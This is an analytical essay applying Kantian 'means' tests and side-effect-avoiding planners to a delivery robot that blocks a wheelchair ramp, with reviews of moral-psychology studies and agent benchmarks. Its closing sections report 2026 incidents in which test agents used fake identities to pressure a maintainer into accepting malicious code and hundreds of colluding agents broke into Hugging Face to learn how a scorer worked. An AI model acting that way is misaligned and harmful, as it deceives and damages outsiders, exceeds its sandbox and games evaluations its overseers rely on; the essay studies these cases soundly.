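An agent can harm people without using them, and a rule about use may not cover that harm. Suppose a delivery robot has to hand over a parcel at the door of an office building, which has steps and a ramp. The robot can only climb the ramp. After giving the parcel to the customer, it stays where it is until its next order comes in. Carol, who uses a wheelchair, can't get in because the robot is blocking the ramp. She is an uninvolved person, because the delivery would have gone just as well if she had stayed at home. The example is not from the literature, but the verdicts on it follow from the definitions as printed.

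### Four models of a blocked ramp

The robot has one action, *park*, with three consequences:

*onRamp* := *park*
*delivered* := *onRamp*
*rampUnusable* := *onRamp*

Its only goal is *delivered*, which is good for the customer. The customer is therefore both a means and an end, and the verdict depends on how the model treats Carol. A modeller could reasonably do any of the following:

- leave out the equation for *rampUnusable*
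- include the equation but give Carol no entry in K
- give Carol a minus for *rampUnusable*
- give Carol a minus for *onRamp*

For the plan tests, we split *park* into two actions. *driveUp* puts the robot on the ramp and makes the ramp unusable, and *handOver* requires the robot to be on the ramp and delivers the parcel. These tests use utilities instead of K, so we assign a utility of 2 to the delivery and −1 to whichever fact is marked minus for Carol.

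| Model | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Do-no-harm | Instrumental-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No *rampUnusable* | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| *rampUnusable* affects nobody | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Minus on *rampUnusable* | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Minus on *onRamp* | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The top two rows pass because the model contains nothing bad. In the other two rows, the delivery is impermissible under Reading 2 because parking causes the event that affects Carol and no goal benefits her. The plan fails the do-no-harm test because the ramp would have stayed free without *driveUp*.

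Reading 1 and the instrumental-harm test give different verdicts on these two rows. If we force *rampUnusable* to be false and leave the robot on the ramp, the customer still gets the parcel, so the blockage is a side effect. If we force *onRamp* to be false, the parcel never arrives, so an event that affects Carol causes the goal and she is a means. The delivery is therefore impermissible, since no goal benefits her. Deleting effects from *driveUp* instead of forcing variables gives the same two results.

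If the robot drives off after an hour and Carol has already gone home, both plan tests miss the harm, as they did with the guard in the cupboard. Adding a permanent fact, *carolWasShutOut*, would again help only the do-no-harm test.

### Where in the chain the harm is attached

The bottom two rows of the table describe the same events. The robot stands in the same place, the parcel arrives and Carol stays outside. The rows differ only in the position of Carol's minus, yet Reading 1 permits the delivery in one and prohibits it in the other.

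The lever story has the same problem, even if K has no entry for *pull* itself. We add a variable for the trolley's position:

*sideTrack* := *pull*
*survive1* := *sideTrack*, and likewise for *survive2* to *survive5*
*survive6* := ¬*sideTrack*

If person 6 has a minus for dying, Reading 1 permits pulling the lever, as it does in the published model. If person 6 instead has a minus for *sideTrack*, because a trolley is now heading towards them, Reading 1 prohibits pulling it. The trolley's presence on the side track both saves the five and affects person 6, so person 6 is a means. Lindner and Bentzen remark that Reading 1 permits negative side effects, but this is true only if the modeller attaches the harm late enough in the causal chain.

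In both examples, parking leads to *onRamp*, where the causal chain forks into one branch that leads to the delivery and another that leads to the blocked ramp. Every event before the fork contributes to the goal, but no event on Carol's branch does. Reading 1 therefore classifies Carol by whether her entry in K comes before or after the fork. It checks whether an event that affects her helps the robot, but not whether the event helps *because* it affects her. Standing on the ramp helps the robot because the door is there, not because the robot is in Carol's way.

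A fixed rule for filling in K would not necessarily solve this. Suppose anyone with an entry for an event must also have one for each of its causes. Carol's minus for *rampUnusable* then requires a minus for *onRamp* and another for *park*. Because *park* causes the delivery, she counts as a means. The same argument applies to everyone affected by an action that achieves at least one of its goals, so Reading 1 would give the same verdicts as Reading 2 on all such actions.

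The opposite rule would attach each harm only to the last event in the chain. That works for Carol and for the man on the side track, but on the footbridge it leaves only the man's death in K, so Reading 1 permits pushing him. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) describes a similar danger, that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if an agent's means include only what is strictly necessary for its end.

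It isn't clear that *onRamp* and *rampUnusable* are separate events. If the ramp is barely wider than the robot, one could say that the robot standing on it and the ramp being blocked are the same event. A modeller who merges the two into a single variable, *rampOccupied*, has to put the minus on that variable, and Reading 1 then prohibits the delivery.

The modeller's own moral views may influence the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Knobe studied how people describe actions, not how they build causal models, but a modeller who thinks the robot parked badly might likewise be more inclined to put Carol's minus on *onRamp*. The test would then return the judgment the modeller started with.

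### Quinn's question

In Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect, it matters whether the victim's involvement furthers the agent's purpose, a question Reading 1 leaves out. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that harm is especially hard to justify when the victim's involvement does further that purpose, because the agent presumes that the victim is available for its purposes.

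A program could approximate Quinn's question by checking whether the agent gains from the victim's presence. We add a background fact, *carolPresent*, and count Carol as a means only if she is one under Reading 1 and her presence is also a but-for cause of a goal. The parcel arrives whether or not she is there, so she is not a means, no matter where we attach her minus. The man on the side track is not a means either, but the man on the footbridge still is, because without him there would be nobody to push.

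But this version permits too much. Suppose Carol is already on the ramp, and the robot shoves her chair aside to get to the door:

*carolMoved* := *shove* ∧ *carolPresent*
*delivered* := *shove* ∧ (*carolMoved* ∨ ¬*carolPresent*)

K marks *carolMoved* with a minus for Carol. If we force *carolMoved* to be false, she is still in the way and the delivery fails, so Reading 1 prohibits the shove. If we force *carolPresent* to be false, the ramp is empty and the delivery succeeds. Her presence doesn't help the robot, so the shove passes the presence check.

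*On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) discusses a related distinction by the philosopher Jonathan Quong between *opportunistic* agency, which uses a person as a tool, and *eliminative* agency, which removes a threat that the person poses. Quong argues that this explains why we may kill innocent people who threaten our lives but not bystanders whose deaths would save us. The paper replies that the distinction is not enough to explain this. Carol is an obstacle but threatens nobody, and the presence check covers only opportunistic agency. Even someone who accepts Quong's view about threats to life would presumably object to a robot that shoves people aside to deliver parcels.

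A version closer to Quinn's question looks at the event instead of the goal. It requires that the event that helps the agent could not have happened without the person:

Means_Q(p): for some v, a ⇝ v and v ▷ p, and *present*ₚ ⇝ v, and v ⇝ g for some g in Goals(a)

Carol's chair can't move aside if she isn't there, so *carolMoved* counts and the shove is impermissible. The robot can stand on the ramp without her, so *onRamp* does not count and the delivery is permissible, whichever event is marked negative for her. The verdict on pulling the lever no longer changes either, because the trolley can be on the side track without person 6. The man on the footbridge is still a means if K has an entry for his being on the track, since he can't be there unless he exists.

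This repair has a practical drawback. Actions have no equations, so they never depend on who is present, and an entry for an action no longer counts. In the false promise example, a modeller would have to add a variable for Alice's parting with her money and move her minus to it. The definition also has the same weakness as but-for tests of causation when an agent deceives two people and needs only one of them.

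With the repair, the test gives a defensible answer to whether the robot used Carol. But it outputs "permissible", just as it would if she had stayed at home, so a user cannot learn from the output that someone could not get into the building.

Showing that the robot did not use Carol does not justify the harm to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect require agents to minimise even the harm they cause as a side effect. It endorses Michael Walzer's argument that they must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to do so. The robot could have backed down the ramp after the delivery, which would have taken a few more seconds.

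Neither the Kantian test nor the double-effect test for plans contains such a requirement. If Carol's harm is attached to *rampUnusable*, the plan's final state is worth 2 − 1 = 1, which is above zero, so the plan passes the double-effect test even if the robot could have delivered the parcel without blocking anyone. A program could report the harm separately by listing every person p for whom a ⇝ v and v ▷₋ p for some v. Carol would be on that list in both models that record her harm.

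### What Reading 2 costs

Reading 2 already prohibits the delivery in both of those models, so a designer who cares about Carol might simply choose it. The trouble is that, as with the child whom a delivery robot amuses, it treats a benefit in the same way as a harm. Suppose it has snowed, and the robot ploughs the ramp to reach the door. Carol arrives later and gets in easily:

*rampClear* := *plough*
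*delivered* := *rampClear*
*carolGetsIn* := *rampClear*

In K, *carolGetsIn* has a plus for Carol. The robot's only goal is the delivery, so Reading 2 prohibits ploughing. Under that reading, the robot may neither block the ramp nor clear it unless one of its goals benefits her. Reading 1 permits ploughing, but would prohibit it if the modeller moved the plus to *rampClear*. The position of an entry therefore matters for benefits as well as harms.

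Some philosophers would take this as a sign that the rule identifies the wrong thing. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, criticises one rationale for that doctrine partly because it would imply, implausibly, that benefiting others as a means is wrong too. Reading 2 goes further by prohibiting benefits that aren't even a means. Lindner and Bentzen could answer that they offer Reading 2 to people who think a Kantian must consider everyone affected. But an agent can consider Carol, notice that a clear ramp is good for her, and still plough it for the sake of the parcel.

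We can avoid the problem with a mixed rule that counts someone as a means if they are one under Reading 1, or if the action causes something bad for them. The ploughing then passes the test as long as Carol's positive value is assigned to *carolGetsIn*. Blocking the ramp fails regardless of where her negative value is assigned. Bob's gift of flowers still fails, because he uses Alice's happiness to please Celia.

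Even the mixed rule prohibits far too much. A robot on a busy pavement makes somebody step aside on almost every trip, and each person who steps aside gets a minus if the model is detailed enough. If staying in the depot affects nobody, the rule permits the robot to stay there and prohibits nearly everything else. The rule also has the loophole that made Emil's operation permissible. If the robot adds the goal of playing Carol a tune she likes, she becomes an end, and the rule permits the robot to block the ramp.

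### People the agent doesn't know about

All of these repairs assume that the model includes Carol. Lindner and Bentzen count only people the agent knowingly affects, so they say they are not using a reader as a means if that reader happens to feel affected by their paper.

Ignoring people the agent doesn't know about makes sense in a test for using someone, because an agent can hardly use a person it has no idea exists. But it makes the test a weaker safeguard. Removing a person from P removes one of the conditions an action has to meet, so it can change the verdict from "impermissible" to "permissible" but never the reverse. The same is true of removing a consequence that is not a goal and that nothing else in the model depends on. A robot with a cruder model of the world therefore passes more often, although it does the same things to people. A manufacturer that wanted a good record on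 the test would have no reason to give its robots a more detailed model, for example by teaching them about wheelchairs.

People don't usually accept ignorance as an excuse when it was easy to avoid. The building has a ramp because some visitors can't use steps, so the ramp is evidence that someone like Carol may come. A modeller who doesn't know Carol could still represent her by adding a placeholder person, "the next visitor who needs the ramp", and a background fact that is true when such a visitor arrives. The modeller could then run the test on a situation in which that fact is true.

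The test still needs a rule for how likely it must be that a visitor will need the ramp. The Kantian test doesn't use probabilities, so Reading 2 would prohibit parking on the ramp at three in the morning as firmly as at nine. Ashton's threshold for oblique intent would add probabilities, but it is meant for harms that are nearly certain. If one visitor in two hundred needs the ramp, the probability of harm would almost always fall below a 90% threshold.

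### Planning so that others can still reach their goals

Researchers in automated planning have approached side effects more directly. An early example is Weld and Etzioni's 1994 do-no-harm rules, which accept harm already present at the start. The rules come in two versions, and the stricter one, as Lindner and colleagues describe it, also prohibits harm that the agent later undoes. If we tell the planner that an unusable ramp is harmful, this version would stop the robot from blocking the ramp even for an hour.

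However, rules that accept existing harm can miss a plan that prolongs it. Suppose a van is blocking the ramp when the robot plans its trip, and the van will leave in five minutes. The robot squeezes in behind it and stays. The ramp is unusable at the start and at the end, so the plan breaks none of Weld and Etzioni's rules, though Carol could have got in if the robot had stayed away. The plan fails the do-no-harm test of Lindner and colleagues, because skipping *driveUp* would have left the ramp free once the van had gone.

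*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change a plan causes that its goal didn't explicitly specify. The simplest way to limit side effects is to choose a plan that causes as few of these changes as possible. This requires no information about Carol, as long as the model has a variable for whether the ramp is usable. But it gives every change equal weight, so blocking the ramp counts no more than moving a doormat.

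Their main proposal looks at what other agents can still do. A plan has a *goal side effect* on someone if they could have reached a certain goal before the plan and can't reach it afterwards. The user supplies a list H of pairs, each consisting of an agent i and a goal G that the agent might have, and gives each pair a weight w. The score of a plan is

the sum of w(G, i) over all pairs in H for which i can no longer reach G.

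To find a plan with the lowest score, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it. Once the robot has reached its goal, a special action saves a copy of the state. The planner then takes each pair in turn and tries to reach that person's goal from the saved state, using only that person's actions. It adds the pair's weight to the score only if it can't reach the goal. The lowest-scoring solution therefore begins with a robot plan that minimises the total weight of the goals it puts out of reach.

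In the main example, a robot truck that leaks oil drives to a factory across a grid it shares with a beaver and a raccoon, which can't cross oily cells. If the truck takes the direct route, the beaver can't reach its tree or its wood and the raccoon can't reach its fountain, so the score is 3 with weights of 1. The truck can clean up to three cells, and cleaning the right ones makes the tree and the fountain reachable, which lowers the score to 1.

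Klassen and colleagues tested the method on twelve problems. In five of them, ordinary plans made at least one listed goal unreachable, though two of those five were versions of a third with irrelevant objects added. Goal-preserving plans made no listed goals unreachable, except for the single goal in the truck example. They took 14 to 97 seconds to find, compared with about half a second for an ordinary plan. The problems were small and hand-built, with two to four listed goals each, so the results show that the method works but not that it would work in a setting as complex as a city street.

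One result shows why counting changes is not enough. In a problem about painting floor tiles, the ordinary plan caused six unrequested changes but made nobody's goal unreachable. The plan with the fewest changes caused only two, but it made one of the listed goals unreachable.

We can apply the method to Carol by listing her with the goal of being inside the building. If the robot ends its plan on the ramp, she can't get there and the score is 1. If it backs down after the delivery, the score is 0, so the planner chooses that plan. The planner computes the harm from what she wants and what she can do, so nobody has to decide whether *onRamp* or *rampUnusable* is bad for her, which avoids the problem that made Reading 1 flip.

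The model needs an accurate list of the actions Carol can take. If the modeller copies the list from other visitors, it will include climbing the steps, and the planner will calculate that she can get in even when the ramp is blocked. Earlier methods had a related problem because they preserved only the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where it can still reach the object but shorter agents can't. Similarly, a robot parked on the ramp can still reach the door while blocking Carol's way.

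If Carol could also use a back entrance on the other side of the block, her goal is still reachable, so the score is 0. For such cases, Klassen and colleagues define a *policy side effect*, which occurs when a particular way of reaching a goal stops working. Blocking Carol's usual route up the ramp counts if that route is on the list.

The weights must also be chosen carefully. One option is to set each weight to the probability that a particular person with a particular goal will act next. If one visitor in two hundred needs the ramp and the rest take the steps, the penalty is 0.005 for blocking the ramp and 0.995 for blocking the steps. A robot that has to block one of them would always choose the ramp. Klassen and colleagues also suggest using the weights to express how important a goal is, which would let a designer give Carol's access more weight than the probability alone would.

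The method also assumes that other agents act only after the robot has finished. If the robot stood on the ramp for an hour while Carol waited in the rain, the score would still be 0 as long as the robot eventually left. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also warn that preserving the listed goals may disrupt people whose goals aren't listed.

The methods differ in what someone has to enter about Carol:

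| Method | What the model has to contain | Result if the robot stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | Carol, and a minus for an event that affects her | depends on which event |
| Reading 2 | the same | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | that an unusable ramp is bad | impermissible |
| Weld and Etzioni's rules | the same | impermissible, unless the ramp was already blocked |
| Fewest changes | that the ramp can become unusable | one more unrequested change |
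| Preserving goals | Carol's goal and what she can do | one goal lost |
| Preserving policies | also the route she takes | one route lost |

The methods in the last three rows rank the available plans without prohibiting any, so the planner still returns a plan even if every plan blocks the ramp. They also don't detect whether an agent used somebody. If lying to the clerk Ann leaves all her goals within reach, a planner that only preserves goals would not penalize the lie.

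### Learned models of the world

So far, people have written each model by hand. A planner can also use a model learned from data, which might include consequences that no programmer thought of. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that learned models could make side effects either easier or harder to avoid.

People who build a model for one task usually include only what matters for that task, so a model of a delivery may have no variable for whether a ramp is usable. A general-purpose learned model could have one, and a planner using that model could detect that parking changes the variable, even if the person who asked for the delivery never thought about ramps.

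On the other hand, people who didn't build the model may not know which variables it has or what they refer to. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a learned predicate called *small*: a user may not know how small an object has to be for it to apply. A variable that seems to mean "the ramp is usable" could cause the same problem. If the training data came mostly from people on foot, the variable might be true whenever a person on foot can squeeze past the robot, even if there isn't enough room for Carol.

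A learned model can also be wrong about what causes what. If nobody in a wheelchair came to the building while the data was being collected, the model may predict that parking on the ramp never keeps anyone out. None of the tests or planning methods above can correct this, because they all take the model's predictions as given.

Even an accurate learned model would not supply K. It might predict that the ramp will be blocked and that Carol will turn back, but someone would still have to record for the Kantian test that this is bad for her. With thousands of variables, nobody could fill in K by hand. Goals may be easier to obtain, since Klassen and colleagues suggest learning people's likely goals from data. However, this is a research proposal, and the examples in their experiments were all hand-built.

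They also mention an approach by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent asks users which features of the world are safe to change. This could catch a side effect the user cares about, but the robot's user is the customer or the delivery company, and neither needs the ramp.

### Side effects of language-model agents

The same question arises for language models that send emails and edit calendars for their users, though there is usually no causal model to inspect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures one kind of side effect in such agents. It introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every change the agent made, removes the authorised ones and a few routine bookkeeping changes, and counts the rest as *collateral damage*.

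Eleven models attempted each task once. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% caused collateral damage, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In about half of the runs that caused damage, someone outside the user's organisation could see an unauthorised change. The models also included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both of which now have successors.

Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. If Alice has sent two emails with the same subject line and the user says to forward "the" email, the agent should ask which one. Every model had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs the model made a change without asking, compared with 8.4% on the other tasks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in training. It compared several ways of training agents on examples of what not to do, and none taught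 an agent to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

The paper's main finding is that 12.8% of successful runs still caused collateral damage. This figure should be read with caution because ambiguous tasks count as successful whatever the agent does. On unambiguous tasks alone, it is 4.1%. Collateral damage was about twice as common when the item belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone or merely involved people outside the organisation. The paper reports this as an association and does not claim that such links cause the errors.

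SABENCH can detect side effects that nobody foresaw, unlike the Kantian test, which treats Carol as unaffected by the action if a modeller forgets to include her. SABENCH's program counts any change that isn't on the task's list of authorised changes as collateral damage, even if whoever wrote the task never thought of it. This works only for changes that the software records.

However, whether a change was authorised doesn't settle whether it hurts anyone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that it measures breaches of authorisation, not harm. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting that people from other organisations will attend. Sending them new invitations counts as collateral damage because the user didn't ask for it. An agent that moves the meeting and tells nobody stays within its authorisation, though the guests may turn up at the wrong time.

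Under the same rule, the delivery robot would pass if the customer had told it to come up to the door, and would fail if it ploughed the ramp for Carol unasked. The list of authorised changes would protect her only if it reflected the claims of people other than the user. The building manager could ensure this by prohibiting robots from stopping on the ramp, whatever the customer has authorised.

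## What experiments and incidents show

Lindner and Bentzen suggest that Reading 1 is probably close to what people ordinarily mean by "using" someone. Psychologists have tested a related claim, that people judge a harm more severely when it helps the agent reach a goal than when it is a side effect. Their experiments can show whether Reading 1 matches people's judgments, but not whether those judgments are correct.

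### How people judge means and side effects

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, asked visitors to a website to rate the main character's action in 30 short stories, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), and analysed the answers of 332 people. The stories formed pairs that differed in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and the man's body slows it enough to save five people. In its counterpart, Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there.

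Neither Dennis nor Evan touches the man, but participants rated Dennis's act half a point more permissible than Evan's on average. The effect size, which is that difference divided by its standard deviation, was 0.29. All six pairs that varied only this factor showed a statistically significant difference in the same direction, with effect sizes from 0.15 to 0.70, three of them close to 0.15. Touching the victim mattered more, at least in the boxcar story. Participants rated Frank's act, pushing the man off the bridge by hand, 1.07 points lower than Evan's.

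The usual comparison between the lever and footbridge cases changes both factors at once. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 64.61% of participants judged it appropriate to sacrifice one person in the lever case, but 26.92% did in the footbridge case. Some of that gap probably comes from the push itself, which is not part of Reading 1.

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants and separated the effect of harm being a means from the effect of bodily contact. In studies that used a rating scale and gave each participant only one version of a story, average ratings for means and side effects differed by 0.99 standard deviations when the harm as a means also involved bodily contact, and by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.80) when it did not. In studies where the same people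 rated both versions, the differences were 0.71 with contact and 0.24 without. Feltz and May found no evidence of publication bias, but the results varied widely from study to study.

Among the explanations they consider is that contact helps people notice that the victim's harm is useful to the agent, in which case Reading 1 captures what people care about. Another is that people react to the combination because it resembles ordinary violence, in which case Reading 1 leaves out one of the things they react to. The question hardly arises for software, because an agent that sends emails has no physical contact with anyone. The smaller figures are therefore the relevant ones for such an agent.

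Feltz and May also describe a pair of stories that removes contact altogether. One is Thomson's looped track, where the man's body stops the trolley. In the other, a boulder stands behind him that could stop it too. Four studies asked whether it was permissible to divert the trolley:

| Study | Loop | Loop with boulder |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
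| May | 77% | 77% |

If K gives the man a minus for being hit, Reading 1 prohibits diverting the trolley in the first story. It permits diverting it in the second, because the boulder would have saved the five without him. Reading 1 is therefore stricter about the plain loop than most participants in three of the four studies.

Replacing but-for causes with Halpern's actual causes makes the match worse. Suppose the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley himself, so that it never reaches the boulder. The boulder is then a backup cause, like Ben, the clerk in reserve. If we hold fixed that the trolley doesn't hit the boulder, the five die unless it hits the man, so he now counts as a means. The repair that protects Ann from a planner with fallbacks would thus prohibit an act that a majority permitted in each of these studies. However, participants may have pictured the boulder stopping the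 trolley, and the stories could be clearer about whether it does.

People also have trouble saying why they distinguish the cases. Cushman and colleagues showed participants pairs of cases side by side and asked them to justify their ratings. The justifications mentioned a difference that could account for the ratings 81% of the time for pairs that contrasted an action with an omission, but only 32% of the time for pairs that contrasted a means with a side effect. In 22% of the justifications for the means and side-effect pairs, participants said they were unsure how to explain their ratings, and in 17% they denied any moral difference. A modeller may therefore apply the distinction when filling in K without being able to state it, which is a reason to write the definition down.

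Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction affects moral judgments mainly by changing whether people think the agent intended the harm. This favours definitions based on the agent's intentions, such as Ward and colleagues', over definitions based only on the causal model. But all these experiments concern who counts as a means, so they don't examine the other half of the Kantian test, by which a goal that benefits the victim can excuse the harm.

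### The HERA group's dilemmas

Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, the researchers behind HERA, ran an experiment on a different question. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (2017) compared dilemmas in which the victim would otherwise live with dilemmas in which the victim would die anyway. The first group includes the lever dilemma and a pregnant woman whose treatment would kill her but save her triplets. The second includes an overloaded boat. If the crew throws the biggest passenger into the sea, the other three survive; otherwise all four drown.

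Kuhnert and colleagues predicted that the boat dilemma would seem easier, because throwing the passenger overboard leaves nobody worse off than doing nothing. They showed 60 people pairs of dilemmas and asked which decision was harder. The lever and pregnancy dilemmas tied at 30 each. Participants judged the lever harder than the boat by 44 to 16, and the pregnancy harder than the boat by 38 to 22. Kuhnert and colleagues report the last result as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) reports the same three comparisons, also with 60 people, so the two publications may describe the same data.

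The study doesn't test Reading 1. It varies whether the death is avoidable, not whether it is useful, and participants rated difficulty after being told to aim at saving lives. Its model of the boat is instructive all the same:

*sinks* := ¬*throw*
*bigPassengerDies* := *throw* ∨ *sinks*
*othersDie* := *sinks*

We can apply the Kantian test to these equations with the goal ¬*othersDie*. If K records only dying as negatively affecting the big passenger, she is not a means under either reading, because she would have died anyway, so the crew may throw her overboard. If K also records *throw* as negatively affecting her, she is a means under both readings and no goal benefits her, so the crew may not throw her overboard.

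### Language models as judges of stories

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built the stories in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* from causal graphs much like those behind Reading 1. When the harm is a means, the action causes the harm, which causes the good outcome. When it is a side effect, the action causes the harm and the good outcome separately. GPT-4 then filled in the details, and people checked the first stage of its output because it did not reliably distinguish means from side effects. The resulting benchmark, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios with eight versions each.

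In an experiment using ten scenarios with mild harms, a hundred people rated harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect, but the estimated difference was only 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.16). Whether the harm would have happened anyway made a difference of 0.24. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both since superseded, showed the same two tendencies.

One of the stories suggests why the first effect might be small. Noor, an architect, can renovate a park by closing it for a while, which would disappoint the residents. The harm-as-means version introduces the closure with the words "as a means to". The closure makes the renovation possible, but the disappointment contributes nothing to it. Reading 1 would treat the residents as means if K marked the closure, but not if K marked the disappointment. A person or a language model could also respond to the phrase without working out the causal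 structure.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares how five frontier models respond to the standard trolley stories when they answer at once and when they reason first. Qwen3.5-397B permitted pulling the lever because it would save the most lives. In the footbridge case, the models disagreed about both the verdict and the moral theory behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposed the push because it "uses them as a mere means to an end". The answer repeats Kant's phrase, but it is weak evidence that the model distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. The footbridge case also adds bodily contact, which could explain the verdict, and the story is familiar enough that the model could be reproducing a textbook answer.

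### From judging to acting

A model that condemns pushing someone in a story may still use people when it has a task to finish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between what models judge right and what they do widens sharply once they act as autonomous agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring an agent's conduct from its answers to questions. It notes a similar gap in people, citing research in which answers to trolley-like dilemmas did not predict what people did in real ones. This also limits what the psychological experiments can show, since their participants judged stories too.

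*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares models' moral judgments with their actions in matched scenarios. One set of 264 scenarios pits a written rule against the interests of an absent third party. The agent can wait for the approval the rule requires while that person suffers an imminent loss, openly break the rule to prevent the loss at no gain to itself, or contact the approver, which keeps to the rule but comes too late. The paper reports that the models' restraint follows the rule even when following it harms someone. Language models wrote the scenarios, and two other models checked which option was more harmful, so people might judge some cases differently.

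The Kantian test would not prohibit waiting either. If the loss occurs in the equation unless the agent breaks the rule, waiting doesn't cause it, just as Bob's refraining doesn't cause Alice to drown. Breaking the rule also passes, because its goal benefits the third party. Only the meritorious principle, which favours the action whose goals benefit the most people, requires the agent to act.

Other benchmarks measure damage during real tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents and defines *harmful success* as completing a harmless task while causing unintended harm, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Recording success and harm together is useful for Reading 1, which counts someone as a means only if the agent achieved a goal. But the definition includes both side effects, such as deleting an unrelated file, and harm the agent may need to cause to finish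 the task, such as weakening access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also counts both kinds of harm as collateral damage, because its authorisation lists specify which fields an agent may change and whether it may notify anyone, but not why an agent made an unauthorised change.

### A maintainer who refused

In the summer of 2026, AI agents affected outsiders during several security evaluations. We represent three of these incidents as small causal models, which are far simpler than the events, and apply Lindner and Bentzen's definitions as printed. We test each incident twice, first on what the agent apparently expected and then on what happened.

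The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* quotes AISI as saying that the maintainer caught the code and refused. The agents ran without the usual safety filters, so these figures don't measure how often publicly available systems take such actions.

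The declared goal was to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), AISI concluded that the deception arose as the agent kept looking for ways to complete its task. Getting the code approved was therefore an inferred, instrumental goal:

*pressured* := *deceive*
*approved* := *pressured* ∧ ¬*refuses*
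*solved* := *approved*

In K, *pressured* affects the maintainer negatively, and the goal is *solved*. Before the attempt, the agent presumably planned on the maintainer giving in, so *refuses* is false. The pressure then causes the goal, which does not benefit the maintainer, so the deception is impermissible under both readings. After the attempt, *refuses* is true and the goal fails. The deception is now permissible under Reading 1, because the goal was not achieved and so the maintainer's treatment did not cause it, but it is still impermissible under Reading 2.

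The project's users would also have been at risk. If we add *usersExposed* := *approved* and mark exposure as negative for them, they count as means under Reading 2 in the first run. In the second run, they don't count as means under either reading, because the maintainer's refusal protected them.

The first verdict holds only if the agent had no other route. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the agent also approached other people directly. If the agent predicted in its plan that one of those approaches would work without the maintainer, the pressure on him was not a but-for cause of the goal, and Reading 1 permits that pressure even beforehand.

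It also assumes that the agent knew the maintainer was real. A passage from AISI's technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised this. On Lindner and Bentzen's view, an agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise would not have used him. Mint describes a separate case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website that, according to OpenAI, it believed was part of a simulation. A test run on that agent's own model of the situation would have had no one to protect.

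### Seven hundred agents at once

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

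The declared goal was to complete the evaluation. METR inferred that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. P has to list persons, so we represent the company by the staff who dealt with the intrusion:

*brokenInto* := *attack*
*staffDisrupted* := *brokenInto*
*scorerUnderstood* := *brokenInto* ∧ *detailsThere*

The background fact *detailsThere* is true if the company's systems held what the agents were looking for. The goal here is *scorerUnderstood*. When the attack is judged beforehand, Reading 1 prohibits it if K gives the staff a minus for *brokenInto*, but permits it if their minus is for *staffDisrupted*, which contributes nothing to the goal. Carol's case at the blocked ramp was sensitive in the same way. When the attack is judged afterwards, Reading 1 also permits it if the agents failed to learn how the scorer worked.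 Reading 2 prohibits the attack in all these cases.

The verdicts would be the same if, contrary to METR's inference, the agents had wanted the answers and needed the break-in to get them. The declared goal can affect the verdicts more. If understanding the scorer would not have helped the agents complete the evaluation, the break-in caused no declared goal, and Reading 1 permits it wherever the minus is placed.

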